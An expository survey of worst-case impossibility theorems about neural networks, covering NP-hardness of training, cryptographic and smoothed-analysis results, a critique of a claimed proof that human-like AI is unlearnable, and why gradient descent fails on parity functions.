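# Worst-case impossibility results about neural networks and what gradient descent actually learns

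## What an impossibility theorem about neural networks claims

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and training is the automatic adjustment of those numbers until the program does a task well. Neural networks have succeeded in practice, but researchers have proved that no efficient method can train certain networks, that certain architectures cannot compute certain functions, and that certain ways of explaining a network can mislead. Most of these theorems are worst-case results, meaning they show that some member of a class is hard or bad but do not show how common such members are. The usual proof constructs the bad member by hand. It does not show whether ordinary training would ever produce that member, and researchers disagree about how much this question should count.

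### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A standard network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $z$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a list of offsets $b$ (the biases), and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, the activation, to every entry: $z \mapsto \sigma(Wz + b)$. A common choice is the ReLU, $\sigma(a) = \max\{0, a\}$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network's depth is the number of layers, and its architecture is their layout. "The weights" often means all the adjustable numbers, including the biases.

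Training needs examples, each an input paired with the desired output. The rule that connects the two is the target function. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, averaged over the examples, and gradient descent lowers it by repeating one small step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ lists all the weights, the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss $L$ rises fastest, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the output layer back to the input layer. Averaging over the whole data set at every step takes a lot of computation, so practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is right on average. *Deep Learning for Solving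 and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) traces the idea to a 1951 scheme by Robbins and Monro. The procedure is not guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss, because the loss of a deep network is not shaped like a simple bowl and descent can stall where no small step helps much.

### What a network can hold and what training finds

Expressivity is the range of functions that an architecture can compute for some choice of weights. Learnability is the range of functions that a given training method finds with a feasible amount of data and computation. Expressivity can be far wider than learnability. For instance, *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that some network can express arbitrary Betti numbers, which count the pieces, holes and cavities of a shape, but warns that the proof does not show that gradient descent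 reliably reaches that network.

Researchers can sometimes construct a network that training does not find. In neural compilation, they write a known algorithm directly into the weights. *Mind The Gap* (2025) describes how conventional training fails to find such programs even for relatively simple problems. The clearest example is the parity function, which outputs whether the number of ones in a chosen set of input bits is odd or even. A small network can compute it exactly, but gradient descent cannot learn it efficiently.

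It therefore matters whether an impossibility theorem is about what a network can compute or what it can learn efficiently. If no setting of the weights computes a function, training cannot find one that does. But if the theorem shows only that no efficient method learns the function, the right weights may still exist, and somebody who knew them could set them by hand.

### Some functions, most functions, trained functions

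Under a worst-case theorem about learning, every efficient method fails on at least one function in a given class. That function may differ from method to method. No single function makes every method fail, because a trivial method that ignores the data and outputs that function succeeds on it.

"Most functions in the class are hard" is a much stronger claim than "some functions in the class are hard", and its meaning depends on how functions are drawn at random. Theorists often draw a network's weights from a bell curve and use the resulting random network as the target. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) reports that such targets get rapidly harder to learn as their depth grows, both in a proof and in experiments with then-current training techniques. This is good evidence about random networks but poor evidence about recognising cats, because nobody has reason to think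 that the rule for which photographs show a cat resembles a random network. Training on real data produces yet another collection of functions, and their properties can't be inferred from the hardness of some or most functions in the class.

People do confuse these statements. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) examines a claimed proof that building human-like intelligence by machine learning is computationally intractable. The proof shows that every learning procedure has some data distribution it cannot feasibly learn. The claimed conclusion is about one particular distribution, that of human behaviour in human situations, but no step of the proof connects the result to that distribution. The paper also notes that nobody has shown that human behaviour has a structure that makes learning it feasible.

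### Four questions

Four questions help to find out what a given theorem covers.

1. Who or what chooses the function?
2. What input distribution does the theorem assume?
3. Which learner or observer does the proof cover?
4. Does the bound bite at real sizes, or only in the limit?

In the textbook definition of learning, an adversary chooses the function, which means that the learner must succeed for all possible weights, including the most difficult ones. This adversary is usually imaginary, but occasionally it is a real person with a motive. Other theorems draw the function at random, or let an adversary choose it and then add random noise to the choice. Very few theorems consider functions found by SGD, which is the case practitioners care about.

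The input distribution describes how likely each input is. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) separates distribution-free learning, where a method must succeed whatever the input distribution is, from distribution-specific learning, where the method's designer knows the distribution beforehand. Whether most networks are hard to learn can depend on whether the input distribution is chosen before or after the network's weights. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, Daniely and Vardi (2020) drew the first-layer weights of a two-layer network at random, then let an adversary who had seen the network choose the inputs. They concluded that most such networks are hard to learn, assuming that no efficient algorithm can tell certain random logic formulas from satisfiable ones. In *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable*,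 Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) instead fixed the input distribution before drawing the network. They showed that an efficient algorithm can then learn most networks of any constant depth to any fixed accuracy, and that ordinary SGD can serve as that algorithm. The two results are compatible because only the first lets the inputs depend on the network's weights.

Some theorems cover every efficient learning algorithm but rely on an unproven assumption, such as the one about logic formulas. Others need no such assumption but cover only statistical query algorithms, which see noisy averages over the data and never individual examples. Gradient descent on the full data set is a statistical query algorithm, but SGD is not necessarily one, because it looks at individual examples. According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), SGD can learn anything that any efficient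 algorithm can learn, and full gradient descent cannot. The result for SGD relies on a contrived, non-random set of initial weights that makes SGD emulate another learning algorithm, so it doesn't describe ordinary training. Theorems about explaining networks involve an observer instead of a learner, and the corresponding question is what the observer may look at.

"Polynomial" and "exponential" describe how the resources an algorithm needs grow as problems get larger without limit, and even a polynomial can be impractically large. In the 2023 theorem of Daniely and colleagues, the running time is the size of the network raised to a power. For depth 3, an error of 0.1 and an activation whose slope never exceeds 1, the main expression in that power is $1120^8$, or about $10^{24}$. No computer will finish such a calculation. This is only an upper bound, so SGD may do better, and they prove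 a far smaller bound for some smooth activations. Impossibility theorems need the opposite check, because a requirement that eventually outgrows every polynomial may be modest at the sizes people use.

### The simplex method: a worst case that practice ignores

The best-known example of a worst-case theorem conflicting with everyday experience comes from linear programming, the problem of maximizing a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The points that satisfy the inequalities form a many-sided solid. If the solid has corners and the expression has a maximum, some corner attains it. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner, always to a better one, and stops when no neighbouring corner is better. A "pivot rule" determines which of the better neighbours comes next.

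In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built a solid on which this walk is terrible. It is a slightly squashed cube in $d$ dimensions:

$$\text{maximise } x_d \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x_1 \le 1, \quad \varepsilon x_{j-1} \le x_j \le 1 - \varepsilon x_{j-1} \quad (j = 2, \dots, d)$$

with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/2. Take $d = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 1/4$. The corners are (0, 0), (1, 1/4), (1, 3/4) and (0, 1), and the second coordinate, which is the quantity to maximise, rises along that list. Start at (0, 0) and use Bland's rule, which always changes the lowest-numbered variable that brings an improvement. The walk visits all four corners, although the best one was next door to the start. Every further dimension doubles the walk: it climbs through one copy of the smaller cube, crosses over, and comes back through a second copy. In 50 dimensions there are about $10^{15}$ corners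 to visit, which takes some 36 years at a million steps a second.

People who use the simplex method don't see this in practice. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, report that the number of steps in practice grows roughly in line with the dimensions of the problem. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, calls the case perhaps the most famous failure of worst-case analysis. He adds that the analysis, taken at face value, wrongly favours the ellipsoid method, which has a polynomial guarantee but cannot compete with simplex on real problems.

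Theorists first tried averages. In the 1970s and 1980s several of them proved that simplex is fast on average over random linear programs. But real programs have structure and random ones have none, so the proofs persuaded few people that the puzzle was over. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, found a measure between the two. Write $C(x)$ for the cost of an algorithm on input $x$, and $g$ for a list of independent random numbers from a bell curve. For inputs of a given size, the three measures are:

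| Analysis | Cost of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Worst-case | $\max_x C(x)$ |
| Average-case | $\mathbb{E}_x\,[C(x)]$ |
| Smoothed | $\max_x \mathbb{E}_g\,[C(x + \sigma \lVert x \rVert g)]$ |

In the smoothed version, an adversary still picks the linear program, but random noise of relative size $\sigma$ then changes every number in it, and the measure is the expected running time on the result. This becomes the worst case as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, and an average case when $\sigma$ is so large that the noise outweighs the adversary's choice. A shorter paper, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, describes the measure as the highest peak left after slightly blurring a plot of running time over all possible inputs. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of simplex, the smoothed running time is polynomial in the size of the program and in $1/\sigma$.

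The theorem is stronger than the observation that bad cases rarely arise in practice. That observation covers only the programs people have tried, and gives no reason to expect the same of the next one. The theorem keeps the maximum over all inputs, so it covers the surroundings of every linear program, including those nobody has written yet. It also supplies a reason: bad programs depend on delicate coincidences among their numbers, which slight noise destroys.

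That claim could have turned out false, as a similar hope for neural networks did, at least in part. In *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) let an adversary choose the weights of a target network, then added small random noise to the weights and drew the inputs from a normal distribution. An earlier algorithm can learn depth-2 networks in this setting. For depth 3, they proved under a cryptographic assumption that learning stays hard despite the noise, so the difficulty does not depend on an exact choice of weights.

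Spielman and Teng's original theorem explained why the simplex method's step count grows polynomially, but its bound was too loose to explain the speed observed in practice. The bound grew as $n^{86} d^{55} \sigma^{-30}$ for $n$ constraints and $d$ variables. The 50-dimensional Klee-Minty cube has 100 constraints, so the first factor alone is $100^{86} = 10^{172}$, far more than the $10^{15}$ steps the method takes there in the worst case. Bach and Huiberts have since reduced the bound to about $\sigma^{-1/2} d^{11/4} \log(n)^{7/4}$.

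The noise is a harder problem because Gaussian noise fills in all the zeros. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that in most real linear programs fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero. If the noise is added only to those entries, Bland's rule still takes exponentially many steps on the Klee-Minty cube. The paper instead models the small random shifts that commercial and open solvers deliberately add to a problem before solving it, as their source code and manuals show. With these shifts and limits on how the problem is scaled, it again proves a polynomial bound. More than fifty years after Klee and Minty, theorists are still arguing about why the worst case doesn't appear in practice.

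### Artefacts of proof, or the only guarantee

Many researchers regard worst cases as artefacts of proof, and their best example is the simplex algorithm. Roughgarden calls the implicit data model of worst-case analysis "Murphy's Law" because it assumes that whatever algorithm one picks, the data will be the worst possible for it. He finds this assumption rather paranoid outside security. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) makes a related complaint, that theorists study a set of problems, often through its worst member, while practitioners care about one particular problem. On this view, a theorem showing that a network might train badly doesn't matter if the network trains well in practice.

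The opposite attitude starts from a difference between linear programs and neural networks. Someone with a linear program can look at it, run it and count the steps, but nobody has a comparable description of the functions that training produces. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a paper on pictures meant to show what parts of an image network respond to, discusses this difficulty. Its counterexamples are made by hand, and the obvious objection is that SGD would never produce them. They are very simple functions from large families, which is a reason not to dismiss them, but they might still be rare for a given set of training data. Deciding the matter would take a refined understanding of which models SGD learns from realistic data, and that would also settle some very large open problems in learning theory. Until then, a worst-case guarantee is the only kind that involves no guess about training.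 Roughgarden grants that this is a real advantage, because users of such a guarantee don't have to know which inputs matter in their application.

Decades of measured running times and several theorems support the view that the simplex method's worst case is an artefact. Making a similar claim about a theorem on neural networks requires the same kind of support, and a general impression that deep learning works is not enough.

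Worst cases are also useful for testing theories, even if they never occur in practice. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) use them this way in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, although they call the hard targets clearly unrealistic given how well deep learning works. Gradient descent fails to learn some targets that a network can represent, so any explanation of why training succeeds that would apply equally to every target must be wrong or incomplete. A better explanation must identify a property that practical targets have and the hard ones lack, and the leading candidates involve some form of simplicity.

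## Training a network is NP-hard, yet training works

Backpropagation ran very slowly in the late 1980s, and its users wondered whether a much better training method existed. Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* showed that there is probably no fast method that always finds the right weights, even for a network with three nodes.

In Blum and Rivest's network, $n$ inputs, each 0 or 1, feed two hidden nodes, which feed one output node. Each node compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold and outputs one of two values. The training problem is to decide, given a list of labelled examples, whether any weights and thresholds make the network label them all correctly. Blum and Rivest proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed set of weights and thresholds, but a fast method for solving the problem would also give fast methods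 for the travelling salesman problem and many others, for which decades of attempts have produced none. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

### From a puzzle to a training set

Blum and Rivest's proof translates Set-Splitting, a problem already known to be NP-complete, into training data. The task in Set-Splitting is to divide a set into two parts so that no subset on a given list lies wholly inside one part. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) states the theorem correctly but misidentifies the problem as 3-Dimensional Matching.

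Each element of the set gets its own input bit. The point with all bits 0 gets the label +, and each point with a single 1 gets the label −. For each listed subset, the point with 1s at exactly the bits of its members gets the label +.

For the set $\{s_1, s_2, s_3\}$ with the subsets $\{s_1, s_2\}$ and $\{s_2, s_3\}$, putting $s_2$ in one part and $s_1$ and $s_3$ in the other solves the puzzle. This solution gives the weights for two hidden nodes, one for each part. Each node has weight −1 on the members of its part and weight $n$ (here 3) on everything else, and it accepts a point if the weighted sum is above −1/2.

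| Point | Label | Node for $\{s_2\}$: $3x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3$ | Node for $\{s_1, s_3\}$: $-x_1 + 3x_2 - x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | + | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | − | 3 | −1 |
| 010 | − | −1 | 3 |
| 001 | − | 3 | −1 |
| 110 | + | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | + | 2 | 2 |

Both nodes accept every + point, and each − point is rejected by at least one node. An output node that computes AND therefore gets all six points right.

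The translation also works backwards. If two hidden nodes and an AND label every point correctly, we can solve the puzzle by putting an element in the first part if the first node rejects its point, and in the second part otherwise. No listed subset can lie wholly in the first part. The first node accepts the all-zero point, so if it rejects each member's point, each member's weight must be negative enough to push the sum below the threshold on its own. Together the weights push it lower still, so the node would reject the subset's point, contradicting that point's + label. The same argument covers the second part, so suitable weights exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Blum and Rivest add six more points in three extra dimensions to rule out every other way for the output node to combine the two hidden nodes.

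### What a larger network changes

The usual reply is that practitioners use networks much larger than the task requires, and that their data don't come from disguised puzzles. Blum and Rivest's paper supports the part about size. They prove that training is also NP-complete for a network with two hidden nodes whose output node computes XOR, meaning that it outputs + when exactly one hidden node fires, provided inputs may take three values. But a single threshold node can label anything this network can if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs. Two weighted sums have different signs exactly when their product is negative, and multiplying them out gives a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products. With 1,000 original inputs, the single node needs about half a million inputs, but linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. The hardness in this case therefore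 comes from requiring a network with only two hidden nodes to fit the data.

A threshold node can single out one corner of the Boolean cube, with weight +1 where the corner has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0. A network with one such node for every positive example fits any consistent training set, and its weights can be read directly from the examples. But the network is useless because it rejects every positive example that wasn't in the training set. Size can make fitting trivial, but learning also requires classifying new examples correctly.

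Later hardness results on fitting leave the same gap between the theorem and what practitioners need. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) proves that optimal training is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which most theorists believe is harder than any NP-complete problem. The paper acknowledges that its proof uses an architecture chosen for its difficulty, while practitioners would often use a fully connected one and might not care about the exact optimum. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest sufficient number of hidden neurons is NP-hard even when the network has a single input, but hardly anyone wants the smallest network.

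Accepting some errors is a less reliable way to make training easy. Blum and Rivest cite a 1987 result by J. Stephen Judd, who showed that training can remain NP-complete even if the network only has to get two-thirds of the examples right. His networks were irregular and grew with the number of inputs, so the result does not carry over to every network.

### When the learner may output anything

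These theorems apply to proper learning, in which the learner must output a network of a prescribed shape. An improper learner may output any program that predicts well on new inputs, including a much larger network. Theorists use cryptography to prove that even improper learning is hard.

The basic argument uses public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore encrypt random bits and collect as many pairs of encrypted and original bits as they like. These pairs are labelled training examples for decryption. If a small network can compute decryption, a method that learns all small networks will learn to decrypt, even if the function it outputs is not itself a small network. So if the encryption is secure, no efficient method can learn all small networks.

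Klivans and Sherstov (2009), in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, applied the argument to very simple networks. A halfspace is the set of inputs that one threshold node accepts. Blum and Rivest's network computes an intersection of halfspaces when its output node is an AND, but Klivans and Sherstov's result requires the number of hidden nodes to grow with the number of inputs. As Daniely and colleagues explain in their paper on smoothed analysis, the proof assumes that the shortest vector problem is hard. The problem is to find the shortest non-zero step between points of a regular grid in many dimensions, and some encryption schemes rely on its difficulty.

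This result makes using a larger network much less reassuring, because no choice of output format avoids the hardness. It doesn't affect the point about benign data, because the inputs in the proof are encrypted messages, which people don't use to train image classifiers.

### A nice target or nice inputs

Ohad Shamir's *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (2018) gives evidence that neither a benign target nor benign inputs are enough on their own to guarantee that a network can be learned.

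Shamir considers targets that are networks with one hidden layer whose weight vectors point in clearly different directions. The learners he studies make the same predictions when all the inputs are rotated or stretched in the same way, as happens with some gradient methods after a standard rescaling of the data. For such a learner, stretching the inputs is equivalent to changing the target's weights. If it could learn one of these targets under every input distribution, it could learn every target in the class, including the cryptographically hard ones. So for each of these targets, there is some input distribution on which the learner fails. The restriction to such learners matters because a method with the target built in would succeed without using the data.

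For the other half, the inputs come from a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian, and the target is a periodic function, such as a cosine, of a weighted sum of the inputs. A modest network with one hidden layer can approximate this target over the range where the data lie. But in high dimensions, for suitable weights, the gradient that a learner computes is almost the same whichever direction the weights point in. The differences shrink exponentially with the dimension, so slight rounding errors hide them. Gradient descent has the same problem with parity functions.

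A wave is an odd thing to want to learn, so a natural next question is whether ordinary networks with one hidden layer become easy under Gaussian inputs. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, answered no for a restricted type of learner. ("One-layer" here means one hidden layer, or depth 2.) Suppose a network $N$ learns labels $y$ by lowering the average squared error. The gradient is

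$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N(x)-y)^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[N(x)\nabla N(x)\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\nabla N(x)\big]$$

and the labels enter only through the last term, an average of the label multiplied by some function of the input. Goel and colleagues proved that any learner which sees the labels only through noisy averages of this kind needs resources that grow faster than every polynomial.

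This covers gradient descent on the full squared error but not SGD, and Daniely and colleagues point out that some learners using other kinds of averages are strictly more powerful. The hard targets are also special, since efficient algorithms for Gaussian inputs exist in two broad cases. One works if the number of hidden neurons stays constant as the problem grows. Another works if the weight matrix is non-degenerate, which roughly means that no hidden neuron's weights are close to a combination of the others'. Small random noise makes almost any matrix non-degenerate, so at depth 2 with Gaussian inputs it removes the worst-case hardness, much as it does for the simplex method.

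Theorists have proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can learn all depth-3 networks from Gaussian inputs. For networks of some larger constant depth, this remains true even if the algorithm can choose any input and see the target network's output.

### Small noise and large noise

Daniely and colleagues disproved the hope that noise would also make depth-3 networks tractable, subject to an assumption about pseudorandom generators. Such a generator stretches a short secret string of bits into a longer string that looks random. Theirs is a very simple type that uses a public, randomly chosen list of small groups of positions in the secret. For each group, it combines the secret bits at those positions into one output bit by a fixed rule. The assumption is that, for a suitable group size and rule, no efficient program can reliably tell the output from coin flips.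 Nobody has proved this, though researchers have studied such generators for two decades and at least one concrete candidate has withstood all known attacks.

This becomes a learning problem if each group of positions is an input and the corresponding output bit is its label. A depth-3 network with the secret written into its weights can compute these labels. If an efficient method could learn such networks, one could train it on some of the examples and test it on the rest. It would do well if the bits came from the generator and badly if they came from coin flips, which are unpredictable. The test would therefore tell the two apart efficiently, which the assumption rules out. So under this assumption, no efficient method can learn these networks, including SGD.

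Noise in the weights doesn't break the construction because Daniely and colleagues built in a safety margin, which has no counterpart in Klee and Minty's cube. The neurons that decide the output are either all clearly off, with inputs of −1 or less, or include one that is clearly on, with an input of 2 or more. The noise almost never moves these inputs by more than 1/2, so the network still gives the right label or one that is easy to correct for.

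Gaussian inputs matter even at depth 2. Daniely and colleagues also consider inputs that are bit strings, mostly 1s, with a little Gaussian noise added. Learning depth-2 networks on these inputs is hard under the same assumption, even though both the weights and the inputs are noisy.

Small noise preserves the adversary's design, while large noise erases it and leaves a roughly random network. Daniely and colleagues studied the large-noise case in their other 2023 paper, which is about learning most constant-depth networks when the input distribution is fixed before the weights are drawn. Their result needs no cryptographic assumption, but it requires the target's weights to be drawn independently from a normal distribution, scaled as practitioners often scale a network's starting weights. It also requires the hidden layers to be wide enough and the inputs to lie on a sphere.

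The proof replaces the activation in every neuron with a polynomial. In a wide random network, the sum arriving at each neuron is approximately normally distributed, and a polynomial of moderate degree approximates the activation well on such inputs. If the polynomial has degree $n$, a network with $i$ layers of weights becomes a polynomial of degree $n^{i-1}$. This degree doesn't depend on the number of inputs, and earlier work had shown that SGD on a ReLU network can learn polynomials of constant degree. Most random networks of constant depth are therefore learnable, because they are close to such polynomials.

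The two papers don't conflict, because the hard targets have a cryptographic secret encoded in their weights, and a random draw almost never produces anything like them. It is hard to say what either paper implies about practice. The target in a training run doesn't hide such a secret, which is a good reason to doubt that the hardness result applies. But the easiness result assumes independent weights, and training makes weights depend on one another. The easiness result also covers only constant depth, so it is compatible with the earlier finding that random networks get harder to learn as they get deeper.

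### A claimed proof about human-like AI

Some researchers draw conclusions about practice from theorems of this kind. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) contains the claimed proof, mentioned earlier, that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs of a situation $s$ and a human behaviour $b$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Dr. Ingenia must find a program $A$, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

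$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $n$ is the length of a situation's description, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that a human might show in situation $s$. The fraction is the score from picking behaviours at random. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than every polynomial. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time. van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and they deliberately keep its requirements weak so that a proof of intractability would mean more.

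The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had already proved intractable. The input is a set of labelled samples, with a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to decide which is true. If a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed, we could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. We would answer "perfect" if the program beat chance and "chance" otherwise. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, so the method can't exist.

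The proof goes wrong when it runs the method on the samples. The method was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the samples come from any distribution that a fast program can generate. Van Rooij and colleagues write that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition". A method could work on human behaviour and fail on these samples, and then there would be no contradiction. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy attributes the error to $\mathcal{D}$, which stands for human behaviour in the informal statement and for an arbitrary distribution in the proof. If $\mathcal{D}$ is arbitrary, the proof can be valid, but it shows only that some efficiently computable functions are unlearnable, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

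He illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "ImageNet labels" throughout. The proof would then show that no feasible method can learn to classify these photographs, although networks have been doing so since 2012. It would also show that nobody can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

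A defence could start from the original paper's claim that it gave Dr. Ingenia ideal conditions, so the real problem can only be harder. But requiring success on every distribution makes the problem harder than the real one, so the result is not a lower bound on the difficulty of learning from people. Guerzhoy also reports that the paper and its first author stress that $\mathcal{D}$ is not completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to sample from it. This condition excludes very little, since it still allows distributions full of strings that no human would ever produce.

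The paper also tries to explain why current systems look so capable. It calls them "decoys" that err in exponentially many situations, and says that anyone who finds them human-like has not tested them critically enough. Tests could show that this is true of particular systems, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which has no bearing on human behaviour unless somebody fills the gap.

Guerzhoy says that inductive bias is not directly an issue in the existing proof, but he raises it as an obstacle to a repaired one. Any real learning method is biased toward some functions over others, as convolutional networks are toward functions that suit natural images. A repaired proof would have to show that no such bias suits human behaviour.

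A more promising repair would borrow from cryptography. People can follow algorithms, including ones that scramble messages irreversibly, so records of human behaviour might contain functions that nobody can learn. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for such calculations. Including their intermediate steps in the data may make learning easy, while removing them makes the problem artificial. AI-by-Learning also only requires a program to beat random guessing on average, which it can do despite a few unlearnable situations. The theorem would therefore hold for real human behaviour only if nearly all of it were as hard to learn as encryption. If behaviours are sentences, for example, random guessing means typing random characters, and a program that always answers "hello" probably does better.

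Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original. His workshop paper of the same year, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), repeats the objection and adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is computationally intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, and he finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP. This argument is effective against the broad claim that no physical process can feasibly produce human-level language. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, whose theorem is about learning from samples of human behaviour, because evolution had no such samples.

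## Parity: a simple function gradient descent cannot find

Parity functions are much simpler than the cryptographic targets. Computing one only requires counting, and a textbook algorithm can learn one from a few examples. The main theorem about learning them shows, without any unproven assumption, that gradient descent on the full data distribution cannot learn them efficiently, whatever network it trains.

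The learner sees random strings of $n$ bits, each labeled with the parity of the bits at a fixed, secret subset $S$ of the positions. The label is 1 if those bits include an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The learner has to predict the labels of new strings. With $n = 100$, there are $2^{100}$ possible subsets, or about $10^{30}$.

### Two hundred examples are enough

Let $s_i$ be 1 if position $i$ belongs to $S$ and 0 if it doesn't. Every example then gives an equation about the $s_i$, in which only odd and even matter. Suppose that $n = 3$ and the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0:

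$$s_1 + s_2 = 1, \qquad s_2 + s_3 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0 \pmod 2$$

Adding the first equation to the third gives $s_3 = 1$. Then $s_2 = 0$ and $s_1 = 1$, so the hidden subset is positions 1 and 3. This is Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations.

For 100 bits, 200 random examples almost certainly determine the subset. A wrong subset gives the right label for a random string half the time, so it fits all 200 examples with probability $2^{-200}$. There are fewer than $2^{100}$ wrong subsets, so the probability that any of them fits is below $2^{-100}$. Gaussian elimination finds the subset in on the order of $n^3$ steps, about a million here, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

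### Why the gradient hardly depends on the answer

Gradient descent has trouble because a nearly correct subset scores no better than a random one. To see this, write every bit as +1 (for 0) or −1 (for 1), and do the same with the labels. The parity function then becomes a product:

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

If we multiply the parity functions for two different subsets, every position they share cancels, leaving the parity of the positions that belong to only one of them. That parity is +1 on half of all strings and −1 on the other half, so any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings. If $S$ has 50 members, a learner that has found 49 of them and predicts with those is right half the time, no better than guessing.

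Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this does to the gradient. Let $p_w(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$, and let the loss be half the average squared error. As in the earlier gradient formula, the labels enter the slope with respect to the $j$-th weight through a single term:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S(x)\,g_j(x)\big], \qquad g_j(x) = \frac{\partial p_w(x)}{\partial w_j}$$

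Apart from its sign, this is the correlation between the parity function and $g_j$, which measures how strongly the output reacts to that weight.

Now hold the weights fixed and go through all $2^n$ subsets. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular directions in space. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of a vector along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than its own squared length:

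$$\sum_S \mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S(x)\,g_j(x)\big]^2 \le \mathbb{E}\big[g_j(x)^2\big]$$

The $2^n$ subsets have to share this fixed total, so the average share is at most $\mathbb{E}[g_j(x)^2]/2^n$. Adding up over all the weights gives

$$\mathrm{Var}_S\big(\nabla L(w)\big) \le \frac{G^2}{2^n}$$

where $G^2$ is an upper bound on the sum of all the $\mathbb{E}[g_j(x)^2]$. The variance measures how much the gradient would typically change if somebody swapped the hidden subset for another one.

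With $n = 100$, the typical change is at most $G/2^{50}$, or about $10^{-15}\,G$. Single-precision numbers have only about seven significant digits, so rounding errors would usually hide the change. A gradient estimated from $B$ random examples has an error of roughly $G/\sqrt{B}$, so detecting the change would take about $2^{100}$ examples. A deeper or wider network does not help, because the bound depends on the architecture only through $G$.

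Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested this experimentally by training a network to compute the parity of randomly chosen subsets of the input bits. The network had one hidden layer of $10n$ ReLU neurons, more than enough to compute any parity function. Learning got harder as $n$ grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. Unlike many asymptotic results, this one therefore matters even for small inputs. There are only about a billion subsets of 30 positions, so an ordinary computer could check them all.

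Parity is hard to learn because the relevant subset of bits is unknown. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a recurrent network that learns the parity of all the bits, a case where the subset is known.

### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns had proved a more general result in the 1990s, which covers every statistical query algorithm. Each query by such an algorithm specifies a function of an input and its label, and returns the function's average over the data, with an error of up to some tolerance $\tau$. For example, a query can measure how often the label is 1 when the first bit is 1. As Furman and colleagues state Kearns's theorem, no efficient algorithm can learn the class of all parity functions from statistical queries. "Efficient" means that the number of queries grows at most polynomially with $n$ and the tolerance shrinks at most polynomially.

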